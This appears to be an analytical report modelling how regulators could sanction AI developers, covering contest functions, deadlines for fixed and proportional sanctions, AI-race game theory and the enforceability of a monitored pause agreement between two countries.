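The exponent m sets how much outspending the other side improves a side's odds. If the regulator is outspent four to one, its chance of winning is 33% when m = 0.5 and 6% when m = 2. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding". Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, interpret m as a measure of noise. When m is close to zero, the result is nearly a lottery, and when m is very large, the side that spends more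 always wins. Nobody knows the right value for a dispute between a government and an AI company.

The formula has a basis beyond convenience, since Stergios Skaperdas derived it in 1996 from a few conditions, which *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) restates in part. More effort must improve a side's chance, and the result between two contestants must not depend on a third. The ratio form also requires that multiplying both sides' efforts by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. This last condition lets a model use q alone and ignore how large the two sides are.

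Hirshleifer doubted that condition. In his alternative, the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts:

```
p = 1 / (1 + exp[u·(D − E)])
```

Under the difference form with u = 0.04, one of the values he plots, a regulator that spends 10 against a defector's 40 has a 23% chance of winning. If both double their spending, the regulator's chance drops to 8%, whereas Tullock's formula with m = 1 gives 20% in both cases. The difference form therefore implies that an enforcer's chance of winning can fall even when the defector grows no faster than the enforcer.

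Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form suits contests with full information and nowhere to hide, while the difference form suits contests with imperfect information and refuges. Sanctions against an AI developer that can move work abroad look more like the second kind. The difference form also allows one side to give up. In his example, a player who values the prize at 100 spends nothing against one who values it at 400, and settles for a 6.7% share. An enforcer that still has plenty of resources could likewise abandon a case because the case is worth so much more to the defector.

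Law can tilt a contest toward the enforcer. Jia and colleagues describe a contest model in which one side's effort counts for more, as when a litigant has the truth on its side. If every dollar the regulator spends counts four times and m = 1, the regulator has even odds against a company four times its size. If the defector doubles in size every year relative to the enforcer, this advantage delays the point of even odds by two years.

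### The latest date for a fixed sanction

In the growth model, the defector's strength is D and the enforcer's is E. Left alone, they grow at rates g and h. A fixed sanction takes away kE a year, a quantity that depends on the enforcer's strength but not on the defector's:

```
dD/dt = gD − kE
dE/dt = hE
```

What matters is the strength ratio q = D/E. Its rate of change is the defector's change measured in units of E, minus the part of q that the enforcer's own growth cancels:

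```
dq/dt = (dD/dt)/E − q·(dE/dt)/E
      = (gq − k) − hq
      = (g − h)q − k
```

If the growth gap g − h is positive, the defector's relative gain, (g − h)q, gets larger as q does, while the sanction stays at k. The two are equal at the tipping point:

```
q_tip = k / (g − h)
```

Below the threshold, the defector loses more to the sanction than it gains, so it shrinks relative to the enforcer and gains even less the next year. Above the threshold, the defector keeps outgrowing its enforcer even under full sanctions.

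Before sanctions begin, q grows from its starting value q0 to q0·e^((g−h)t) after t years. Setting this equal to the tipping point and taking logarithms gives the latest starting date:

```
T = ln[ k / ((g − h)·q0) ] / (g − h)
```

Suppose the growth gap is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) a year, so the defector's strength relative to the enforcer's doubles each year. The defector starts at a tenth of the enforcer's strength, and the sanction removes strength equal to half the enforcer's own each year (k = 0.5). The tipping point is then 0.72 of the enforcer's strength, and the latest starting date for the sanction is 2.85 years away. The defector is still weaker than the enforcer at that date, so an enforcer that waits until the two are equal starts about six months too late.

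| Sanctions begin after | q at that point | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.10 | defector's strength gone in under 3 months |
| 1 year | 0.20 | gone in under 6 months |
| 2 years | 0.40 | gone in 14 months |
| 2.8 years | 0.70 | gone in 4.9 years |
| 2.9 years | 0.75 | defector keeps growing, and q is 1.5 five years later |

Sanctions that begin just before the deadline work only if the enforcer can keep them up for years. An enforcer that can sustain them for only one year has to begin by year 1.85. The equations so far also leave out the harm sanctions do to the enforcer. If sanctions reduce its growth rate by 0.1 a year while they last, the deadline moves from year 2.85 to year 2.66.

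Doubling k adds exactly one year, because it doubles the tipping point and the defector takes a year to double. Halving q0 also adds one year. Halving the growth gap moves the latest date to 7.7 years, because it doubles both the tipping point and the time the defector needs for each doubling. A sanction would have to be about 29 times as heavy to add as much time. Enforcers who can choose will therefore usually gain more time by slowing a defector down or helping compliers grow than by imposing heavier fixed penalties.

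### When giving in pays

A real defector would probably give in before sanctions destroyed it, so what it would lose by complying matters too. Let a be the growth rate that the defector would lose by following the rule. It loses aD a year if it complies and kE a year if it defies the sanctions. A short-sighted defector that compares only these two losses will comply as long as q is below k/a. If skipping safety work adds 0.2 a year to its growth, k/a is 2.5, and q takes 4.6 years to reach that level. In that case, sanctions could still change the defector's behaviour well after they could no longer shrink it.

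The deadline also depends on how patient the defector is. A defector as strong as its enforcer (q = 1) would grow more slowly at first if it defied the sanctions than if it complied. But a fixed sanction matters less as the defector grows, while the loss from complying compounds, so after about six years the defector would be larger than if it had complied, and it would stay larger. For a defector that cares only about its size in the distant future, the deadline is again the tipping point, however small a is. Investors who want to own the dominant AI company in ten years may therefore be harder to deter than those who watch next year's profit.

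### When no window closes

A proportional sanction takes a share s of the defector's strength each year, so its effect grows with the target:

```
dq/dt = (g − h − s)·q
```

Whatever the defector's starting size, it shrinks relative to the enforcer if s is larger than the growth gap, so there is no last date for starting sanctions. If s is smaller, the defector outgrows the enforcer even when sanctions start on the first day. With a growth gap of 0.693, at which the defector doubles relative to the enforcer every year, the sanction has to remove more than half of the defector's strength annually. Europe's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A company that lost 4% of its strength every year would need almost 13 months instead of 12 to double relative to the enforcer.

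Smaller shares may still deter. A growing defector loses a by complying and s by defying, so it does better to comply whenever s is above a, however large or patient it is. In the example, a sanction of 0.25 per year would be enough to deter the defector, though far too small to shrink it.

Ecologists have studied the same mathematics for decades, with fish as the defectors and harvesting as the sanctions. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) describes a fishery model in which a constant quota creates an unstable threshold. A stock that drops below it dies out in finite time, while a stock above it recovers. A fishery manager wants to keep the stock above the threshold, whereas an enforcer wants to catch a defector while it is still below. Harvesting a constant proportion of the stock creates no such threshold.

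Fish stocks also stop growing when they fill their habitat, and a defector might similarly run out of customers or electricity. Suppose its relative growth slows as q approaches a ceiling K, so that it gains (g − h)q(1 − q/K) a year. This gain is at most (g − h)K/4. With the numbers above, a fixed sanction of 0.5 exceeds the gain at every size if K is below 2.9. So a fixed sanction has no deadline either if the defector could never have become more than about three times as strong as its enforcer.

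Capping a proportional sanction brings back the deadline for enforcement. *Harvesting Fisheries Management Strategies With Modified Effort Function* describes proportional harvesting with an upper limit on the catch, and the unstable threshold returns above that limit. Similarly, a fine of 10% of revenue with a maximum of $1 billion would act like a fixed sanction for any company with revenue above $10 billion.

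The contest success function can act as a cap even when the law contains none. Suppose an enforcer that always won would take a share s each year, but it wins with probability 1/(1 + q). The expected sanction is then s·q/(1 + q), which levels off at s however large the defector becomes. The tipping point is

```
q_tip = s / (g − h) − 1
```

A sanction with s = 1.39 would take three quarters of the defector's strength in a year if the enforcer never lost. With the growth gap still at 0.693, its tipping point is 1, and the latest starting date is 3.3 years away. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) contrasts harvesting that rises steadily with the stock, which depletes the stock gradually, with harvesting that levels off, which can make the stock collapse suddenly. A percentage written into law therefore keeps the window open only if the enforcer can still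 collect it once the defector is very strong.

### Uncertainty about the date

An enforcer would have to know the growth gap to use the formula, and small errors matter. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 0.347 or 0.693. The latest dates are then 7.7 and 2.85 years, respectively. Planning for the average gap gives 4.35 years, but if the higher figure is right, the defector will by then be almost three times as strong as the tipping point allows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) handles a related problem, in which a regulator does not know how productive safety work will be, by planning for the lowest productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. Enforcers could likewise plan for the fastest growth that remains plausible. The drawback is that they will sometimes impose burdensome sanctions years before they need to.

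Barnett (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about governments' ability to restrain AI development in *The Closing Window*. He argues that nobody currently knows how widely AI chips can spread, or how capable a model can become, before governments lose that ability, and that they may recognise such a threshold only after crossing it. He recommends early action that keeps options open, such as tracking chips.

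A single number for strength also leaves out whether a harm can be reversed. Barnett classes AI companies' political influence as reversible, but regards algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A sanction that shrinks a company does not take back the methods it has published or the models that others have copied. To prevent those harms, enforcers have to act before release, whatever the value of q.

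### Hidden defection

The growth model assumes the enforcer sees every violation. In *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018), inspectors catch a defector with probability p, so a fine of β costs the defector pβ on average. Adding this to the growth model replaces k with pk. An enforcer that catches half of all violations has to start a year earlier, by year 1.85.

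Detection may also get worse over time. If p starts at 1 and halves every year, this has the same effect on the latest date as doubling the growth gap, and the window closes after 11 months. Barnett gives a reason to expect some decline. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, which will eventually let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

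In Chen and Szolnoki's game, players share a renewable resource, and the reward for taking too much falls as the resource is depleted, which limits the temptation to cheat. In one case, the expected fine is 0.1 and the reward for cheating is 0.25 when the resource is full. The reward exceeds the fine until the resource has fallen to 40% of its capacity, and the population settles with 60% of players complying. An AI race may lack this limit, because the reward for skipping safety work may keep rising as the technology improves, and a fixed fine would fall further behind it.

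### Several defectors at once

An enforcer with limited capacity has to divide it among offences. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) describes how this can make crime self-sustaining, because more offences mean less punishment for each, which encourages more offences. A place can therefore have either a high or a low crime rate with the same laws and police.

The growth model gives a similar result. Suppose two identical defectors each have 0.37 of the enforcer's strength after 1.9 years. Either one alone would be well below the tipping point of 0.72, above which a defector escapes. If the enforcer splits its sanction evenly, the tipping point for each falls to 0.36 and both escape. If it concentrates on one, it destroys that one in just over a year, but the other grows to 0.77 in that time and escapes.

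Kleiman's remedy is to concentrate punishment and warn the targets directly. This works much better if defectors respond to threats. If the first defector gives in as soon as it sees that it will face the whole sanction, the enforcer can turn to the second while it is still at 0.37. Simulations in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) showed that concentrated sanctions could move a population from high to low violation with less punishment than random enforcement, especially after a warning. AI developers are few and easy to identify, so they should be easier to warn than thousands of street offenders. But each developer must believe that the enforcer will carry out its threat, and a patient defector close to the tipping point has reason to test that threat.

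### Enforcers that weaken or harden

In the threshold model, every complier who defects leaves one fewer punisher. The growth model leaves out this link, and the enforcer grows at rate h regardless of compliance. If the enforcer is a coalition, its growth rate falls when members leave. A drop of 0.1 a year brings the latest date forward from 2.85 to 2.3 years. Departures could also lead to more departures, if a stronger defector tempts more members to leave, and then no formula with a constant growth gap would give the right date.

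Enforcers may also respond by getting tougher. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) notes that real institutions often intensify enforcement as defection spreads and relax it when cooperation prevails. If enforcers increase the sanction at a continuous rate of 0.1 a year, the latest date moves back to 3.6 years, and if they raise it as fast as the growth gap, the window never closes. But institutions that follow this pattern are most relaxed while defectors are few and small, which is when a fixed sanction works fastest.

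## What do models of an AI race say about sanctioning a faster rival?

In models of an AI race, a developer can help safe development spread by slowing down an unsafe rival, even if it slows itself down just as much. But a sanction of fixed size has much less effect on a much faster rival. The main race model also assumes that a sanction works equally well however far ahead the rival gets, whereas in the growth model a fixed sanction matters less as the defector grows.

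### The race and its dilemma zone

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides the basic model. Two developers race to complete W steps of work. The first to finish wins a prize B, such as control of a market, and they split it if they tie. In each round, a complier pays a cost c for safety and advances 1 step, while a defector pays nothing and advances s steps (s > 1). The two also share a benefit b each round from selling intermediate products, and the faster one gets more of it. A defector that wins or ties has a probability p_r of losing everything in a disaster caused by its unsafe work.

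The table shows what the developer in each row earns per round on average, with W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6.

| | Against a complier | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Complier** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Defector** | 61 | 31 |

Two compliers earn more than two defectors, but each developer earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Nearly all of the money comes from the prize, which is worth 100 a round to a developer that finishes in 100 rounds and 150 to a defector that finishes in 67.

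When the prize dominates in this way, the other payments can be ignored. Two compliers each get half of B/W per round, and two defectors each get half of sB/W if no disaster happens. Compliance is therefore better for both when

```
1/2 > (1 − p_r)·s/2,   which gives   p_r > 1 − 1/s
```

Whether compliance spreads is a separate matter. Developers again imitate whoever earns more, and the behaviour that does better against an even mix of compliers and defectors is more likely to take over. A complier gets half the prize against another complier and nothing against a defector. A defector gets the whole prize against a complier and half against another defector, and gets it s times as fast. Compliance does better when

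```
1/2 + 0 > (1 − p_r)·(s + s/2),   which gives   p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)
```

Han and colleagues call the range between these two values the dilemma zone. Within it, developers would be better off if all complied, but defection spreads anyway. For s = 1.5, the zone runs from a disaster risk of 0.33 to 0.78. Above it, fear of disaster is enough to keep developers complying. Below it, the risk is so small that developers as a group gain from the extra speed.

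Copying the rival's last move does not shrink the zone. A developer that does this matches the rival's speed from the second round on but never makes up the half step it lost in the first, so the defector still wins the whole prize.

### Slowing down an unsafe rival

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a punisher to the race. The punisher always complies. If its rival makes an unsafe move, the punisher slows the rival from the next round on and gives up some of its own speed. It might, for example, report misconduct to the authorities or refuse to collaborate.

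In the simplest case, both lose the same amount of speed, d, which is smaller than s. The defector advances s steps in the first round and s − d in every later one, so it needs

```
r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − d) = (W − d)/(s − d)   rounds
```

It still wins, because the difference between the two speeds has not changed. But it now has to wait longer for the prize, which is worth B/r a round instead of sB/W. Putting this into the earlier comparison gives the condition for punishers to do better than defectors:

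```
B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)·[sB/(2W) + B/r]

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)
```

(Han and colleagues print 2Wr in the final condition, but their own preceding line gives 2W/r.) When W is large, 2W/r is close to 2(s − d), and the condition becomes roughly

```
p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2d)
```

When d = 0, this is the old upper edge of the dilemma zone. As d approaches s, it falls to the lower edge and the dilemma disappears.

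Suppose that a sanction slows the defector by d = 1.125 steps a round. A defector with speed s = 1.5 then advances only 0.375 steps a round and needs 264 rounds to finish instead of 67, and the upper edge of the zone falls from 0.78 to 0.56. A defector with s = 3 still advances 1.875 steps a round and needs 53 rounds instead of 33, so the edge falls only from 0.89 to 0.85. In both cases, the punisher loses more than its whole speed of 1 and stops making progress.

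The next table compares this fixed sanction with a proportional one that always takes three quarters of the defector's speed.

| Defector's speed s | Dilemma zone without sanctions | Upper edge, fixed sanction (d = 1.125) | Share of the zone removed | Upper edge, proportional sanction (d = 0.75s) | Share of the zone removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.56 | 50% | 0.56 | 50% |
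| 2 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.73 | 30% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.85 | 17% | 0.78 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.92 | 9% | 0.87 | 50% |

The share removed is d/(3s − 2d), which shrinks as s grows if d is fixed but stays the same if d is a constant fraction of s. Han and colleagues hold that fraction constant in their plots across different speeds, so the plots don't show a fixed sanction weakening as s grows. The proportional sanction also slows the punisher more. At s = 3, the punisher loses 2.25 steps a round, more than twice its original speed, so it would lose progress it had already made.

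### Why inefficient punishment can still help

Han and colleagues found that a sanction that hurts the punisher as much as the target can work in a race, though it is usually not worthwhile in public goods games. In the example with s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, a defector earns 61 a round against a complier that does not punish, but only about 17 against one that does. Punishing takes the complier from earning 0.6 a round to losing about 1. Both lose the same amount of speed, but the defector's earnings fall far more because the complier was going to lose the race anyway and had little use for its speed.

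This will not hold for enforcers that have more to lose than a developer that has already been beaten. Second-order free-riders, which comply but never punish, are also a problem because they do as well as punishers once defectors are gone. The population may therefore cycle between defection, punishment and compliance that no one enforces.

A sanction's effect also depends on what it takes away. In the short race above, a defector facing a complier makes 2.4 a round from selling products and 150 from the prize. Han and colleagues report that their results did not change when defectors risked being caught and losing everything they earned in that round. A fine on this year's revenue would likewise do little to deter a company that expects to win the whole market soon, while a measure that slowed its research might. But in the 2019 model's race of a million steps, the prize is so distant that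 current income matters more, and a high enough chance of being caught and losing a round's income keeps defection rare.

### When punishment is too strong

Punishment can also suppress fast development that would have left the developers better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Suppose that a punisher slows a defector with s = 1.5 by 1 step a round and itself by only 0.2. The punisher then moves at 0.8 and the defector at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race and its behaviour spreads, even where the disaster risk is only 0.1. At that risk, two defectors would each earn 69 a round, while two compliers would each earn only 51.

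*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes how punishers can preserve low-risk innovation by sanctioning only developers that voluntarily committed to the safety rule. Unsafe development still falls considerably in the dilemma zone.

The argument about over-regulation depends on whose losses are counted. The 2019 model gives the same zones when the developers share the damage from a disaster, but it leaves out harm to everyone else. If an accident would also hurt the public, unsafe development may be undesirable at a risk of 0.1 even though it benefits the developers, so regulation that looks excessive in the model may be justified.

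Rewards avoid the problem in a different way. In the 2020 model, a rewarder gives up some of its own speed to make another complier faster. If two rewarders meet, each gains a net boost equal to the speed it receives minus the speed it gives. Rewarders do better than defectors when

```
p_r > 1 − (1 + net boost)/(3s)
```

At s = 1.5, a reward with a net boost of 1 lowers the upper edge of the original dilemma zone from 0.78 to 0.56, as the fixed sanction did. At s = 3, the reward lowers the edge from 0.89 to 0.78, while the fixed sanction lowered it only to 0.85. By this formula, a fixed reward removes the same share of the zone however fast the defector is.

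But rewarders do not last, because compliers that accept rewards without giving any earn more and replace them. Defectors then replace those compliers wherever the risk is low enough. Rewards therefore do not suppress low-risk innovation, but they also offer limited protection in the dilemma zone. In Han and colleagues' simulations at s = 1.5, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as well as rewards did, except where rewards were both large and very efficient.

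### What happens if the sanction starts late

Han and colleagues assume that the sanction reduces a defector's speed by the same amount whether it is one step from the finish or has just started. In their model, a lead gives the defector no extra power to resist.

Even so, a small change to their model produces a deadline. Suppose the punisher does nothing for the first k rounds. The defector covers ks steps at full speed and the rest at the reduced speed, so it needs

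```
r = k + (W − ks)/(s − d)   rounds
```

With W = 100, s = 1.5 and d = 1.125, r is about 267 − 3k. At a disaster risk of 0.6, and counting only the prize, punishers do better than defectors if r is above 200, so they must start punishing within the first 22 rounds. An unpunished defector would finish in 67 rounds, which puts the deadline about a third of the way through the race, even though the sanction does not weaken over time. If the defector's lead also weakened the sanction, the deadline would come sooner.

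### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

The models assume that a defector stays a defector until it imitates someone more successful, but real developers may react to the race while it is going on. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this online with pairs of people who played rival companies, and analysed 338 participants in 172 pairs.

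In each round, both players chose Safe, which advanced them 1 step, or Unsafe, which advanced them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more each round, with 2.4 units against a rival playing Safe and 2 against one playing Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

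| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Prediction of the evolutionary model with strong imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed Fernández Domingos and Han's model. People responded to the risk far less than the model's players do. A version with weak imitation and more random behaviour fits better, but Fernández Domingos and Han chose its settings to match the data. Neither of their preregistered hypotheses held up. Participants behaved no more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their taste for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

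The results about falling behind come from exploratory analysis. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In the full statistical model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first choice, the effect was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. The rival's behaviour was a more reliable predictor, with the odds of choosing Unsafe about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one.

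Players could not sanction each other, so the experiment does not test punishment directly, but it suggests that slowing a rival could backfire. A defector that loses its lead might cut more corners to recover it, and a punisher that slows itself down to sanction a rival might be tempted to give up on safety as it falls behind. The models leave out both reactions.

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race, which is relevant if the defector is an AI system. In the first five rounds, the models' rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). It is unclear how well such models understand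 the game. In a separate test by Pham and colleagues, a small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

### Races between unequal developers

In Han and colleagues' race, developers differ only because some skip safety work. Other models start with unequal developers, though not always unequal in strength. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which some developers have many more competitors than others. This inequality made unsafe development rarer under almost all conditions, which suggests that regulators might influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies. But the well-connected developers were no faster than the rest, so the result doesn't show how a regulator could restrain a leader whose advantage is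 growing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work) even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI's arrival, but whether this makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

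*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that each choose whether to pause or to race toward AI far beyond human ability. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The model doesn't include sanctions, but this case is relatively favourable for enforcement because the defector starts out weaker than the state that would have to punish it.

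*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest of these models to modeling a sanction that depends on the lead. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a constant rate g, which is less than 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. They can avoid this by *pacing*, or developing only as fast as safety research allows. If one firm stops pacing, the other sanctions it by racing too.

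Suppose safety research advances at a fraction g of top speed. A firm that can hide its progress for a time L can then race in secret and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. If g is one half, a year of hidden racing produces a lead worth half a year of racing. The rival can then match the defector's speed but cannot close the gap, so the defector keeps earning extra profits until a disaster happens. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms will not keep pacing if the risk of disaster is low, however short the delay, and that they can keep pacing if the risk is high enough, however long the delay. At intermediate risk, pacing can last only if L is at most a critical value L*.

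This differs from the enforcement window in the growth model. A rival that starts racing reduces the defector's profits by the same percentage each year, so the sanction does not weaken as the lead grows. The sanction fails at intermediate risk because it comes too late to take back what the defector has already gained. A compliant leader is in a better position because a follower that cheats must first erase the lead, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out for agreements between two countries.

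Slow detection can also prevent firms from stopping in the first place. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can stop development for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. If the delays are long enough, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until a disaster occurs. In their later paper, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay by revealing progress before a model is released.

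## How long could an agreement to pause AI stay enforceable?

An agreement between two countries to pause AI development could become unenforceable in under two years, even if both comply and neither gains on the other. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower that both stop improving their AI systems but keep installing chips. The later a country secretly breaks the agreement, the more computing power it has, so the breach succeeds faster and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's main example, enforcing the agreement is no longer worthwhile after 18.9 months.

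The sanction for breaking the agreement is a return to racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms. In the growth model above, the window for enforcement closes because the defector has grown. Here, when the agreement fails, neither country's AI has improved, but both countries have a larger hidden capacity to break out of the agreement.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

*Catch-up time* is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. It can be much longer than the follower's lag while both were advancing, because of *diffusion*, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader to followers. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, but as it gets closer, less remains to copy and it has to rely on its own research.

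Suppose the follower is 100 points behind on a capability scale. Its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. While both countries advance, the follower improves by 16.7 points a month, which keeps it six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower covers 69 points in the first six months but needs another six months to cover the last 31 points.

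With G for the gap, a for the follower's own research and δ for the rate of diffusion:

```
dG/dt = −(a + δG)

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ
              = ln(1 + 13.3/3.4) / 0.133 = 12 months
```

In the second formula, G is the gap at the moment the leader stops.

The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The forecasting group estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, these estimates imply that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly.

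A leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it. In Gan's simulations, such a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if safety research continues. A mutual pause can last longer, and lowers the probability to 7% if it lasts two years and 2.3% if it lasts three. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's development continues anyway, the risk is 79% even after a two-year mutual pause.

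### Why the time to respond shrinks

The *response window* is the time a country has to detect and answer a secret breach before it succeeds. If the follower commits the breach, the window equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart development.

The capability gap that inspectors can see stays the same during the pause. But in Gan's model, installed computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research could run twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. In the 100-point example, that research would add 6.8 points a month after one year and 13.6 after two, and the formula gives catch-up times of about 8 and 5 months. Gan's full model gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

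A detection standard that was good enough at the start can therefore fail later. If inspectors reliably find a breach within ten months, the leader has at least two months to respond to one that began on the first day before the violator overtakes it. A violator that started a year into the pause would overtake the leader more than a month before the ten months were up.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), by the research group Forethought, makes a similar argument about Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends for the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought uses the plan's own estimate that every tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year could then take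 two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller speedup, with research becoming about three times as fast for every tenfold increase in computing power.

### When a breach pays

Gan gives each country the same payoffs:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over how advanced AI is used is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, but a country that successfully breaches the agreement gets all of it. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that breaches successfully gets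 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0. Monitoring changes this by giving the other country a chance to restart in time. If inspectors would find an ongoing breach at an average rate of m times a month, they catch it within a response window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A defector caught in time gets the racing payoff of 1.0. Monitoring deters a breach when gambling on success is worth no more than complying:

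```
3.2·e^(−mw) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w
```

At the start of the pause, w is 12 months, and m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average, to deter a government that weighs its expected payoff. At that rate, inspectors would catch only 32% of breaches in time, so a government that broke the agreement anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would require an m of 0.19, more than three times what the two countries would pay for in this example.

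### The closing date

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint. This sets a maximum:

```
m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556
```

The shortest response window that allows both deterrence and consent is then

```
w = 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months
```

Gan calls this the *critical window*. An agreement is *supportable* while the response window is at least this long.

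| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff from keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The response window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breach, but each country would get only 0.70 after paying them, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The agreement therefore ends while enforcement is still possible, because it has become too expensive.

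The date is sensitive to most of the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never supportable |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
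| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never supportable |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |

Reducing the cost of monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is supportable until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. By then, the leader would restart on schedule before a breach could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, which is always longer than the response window.

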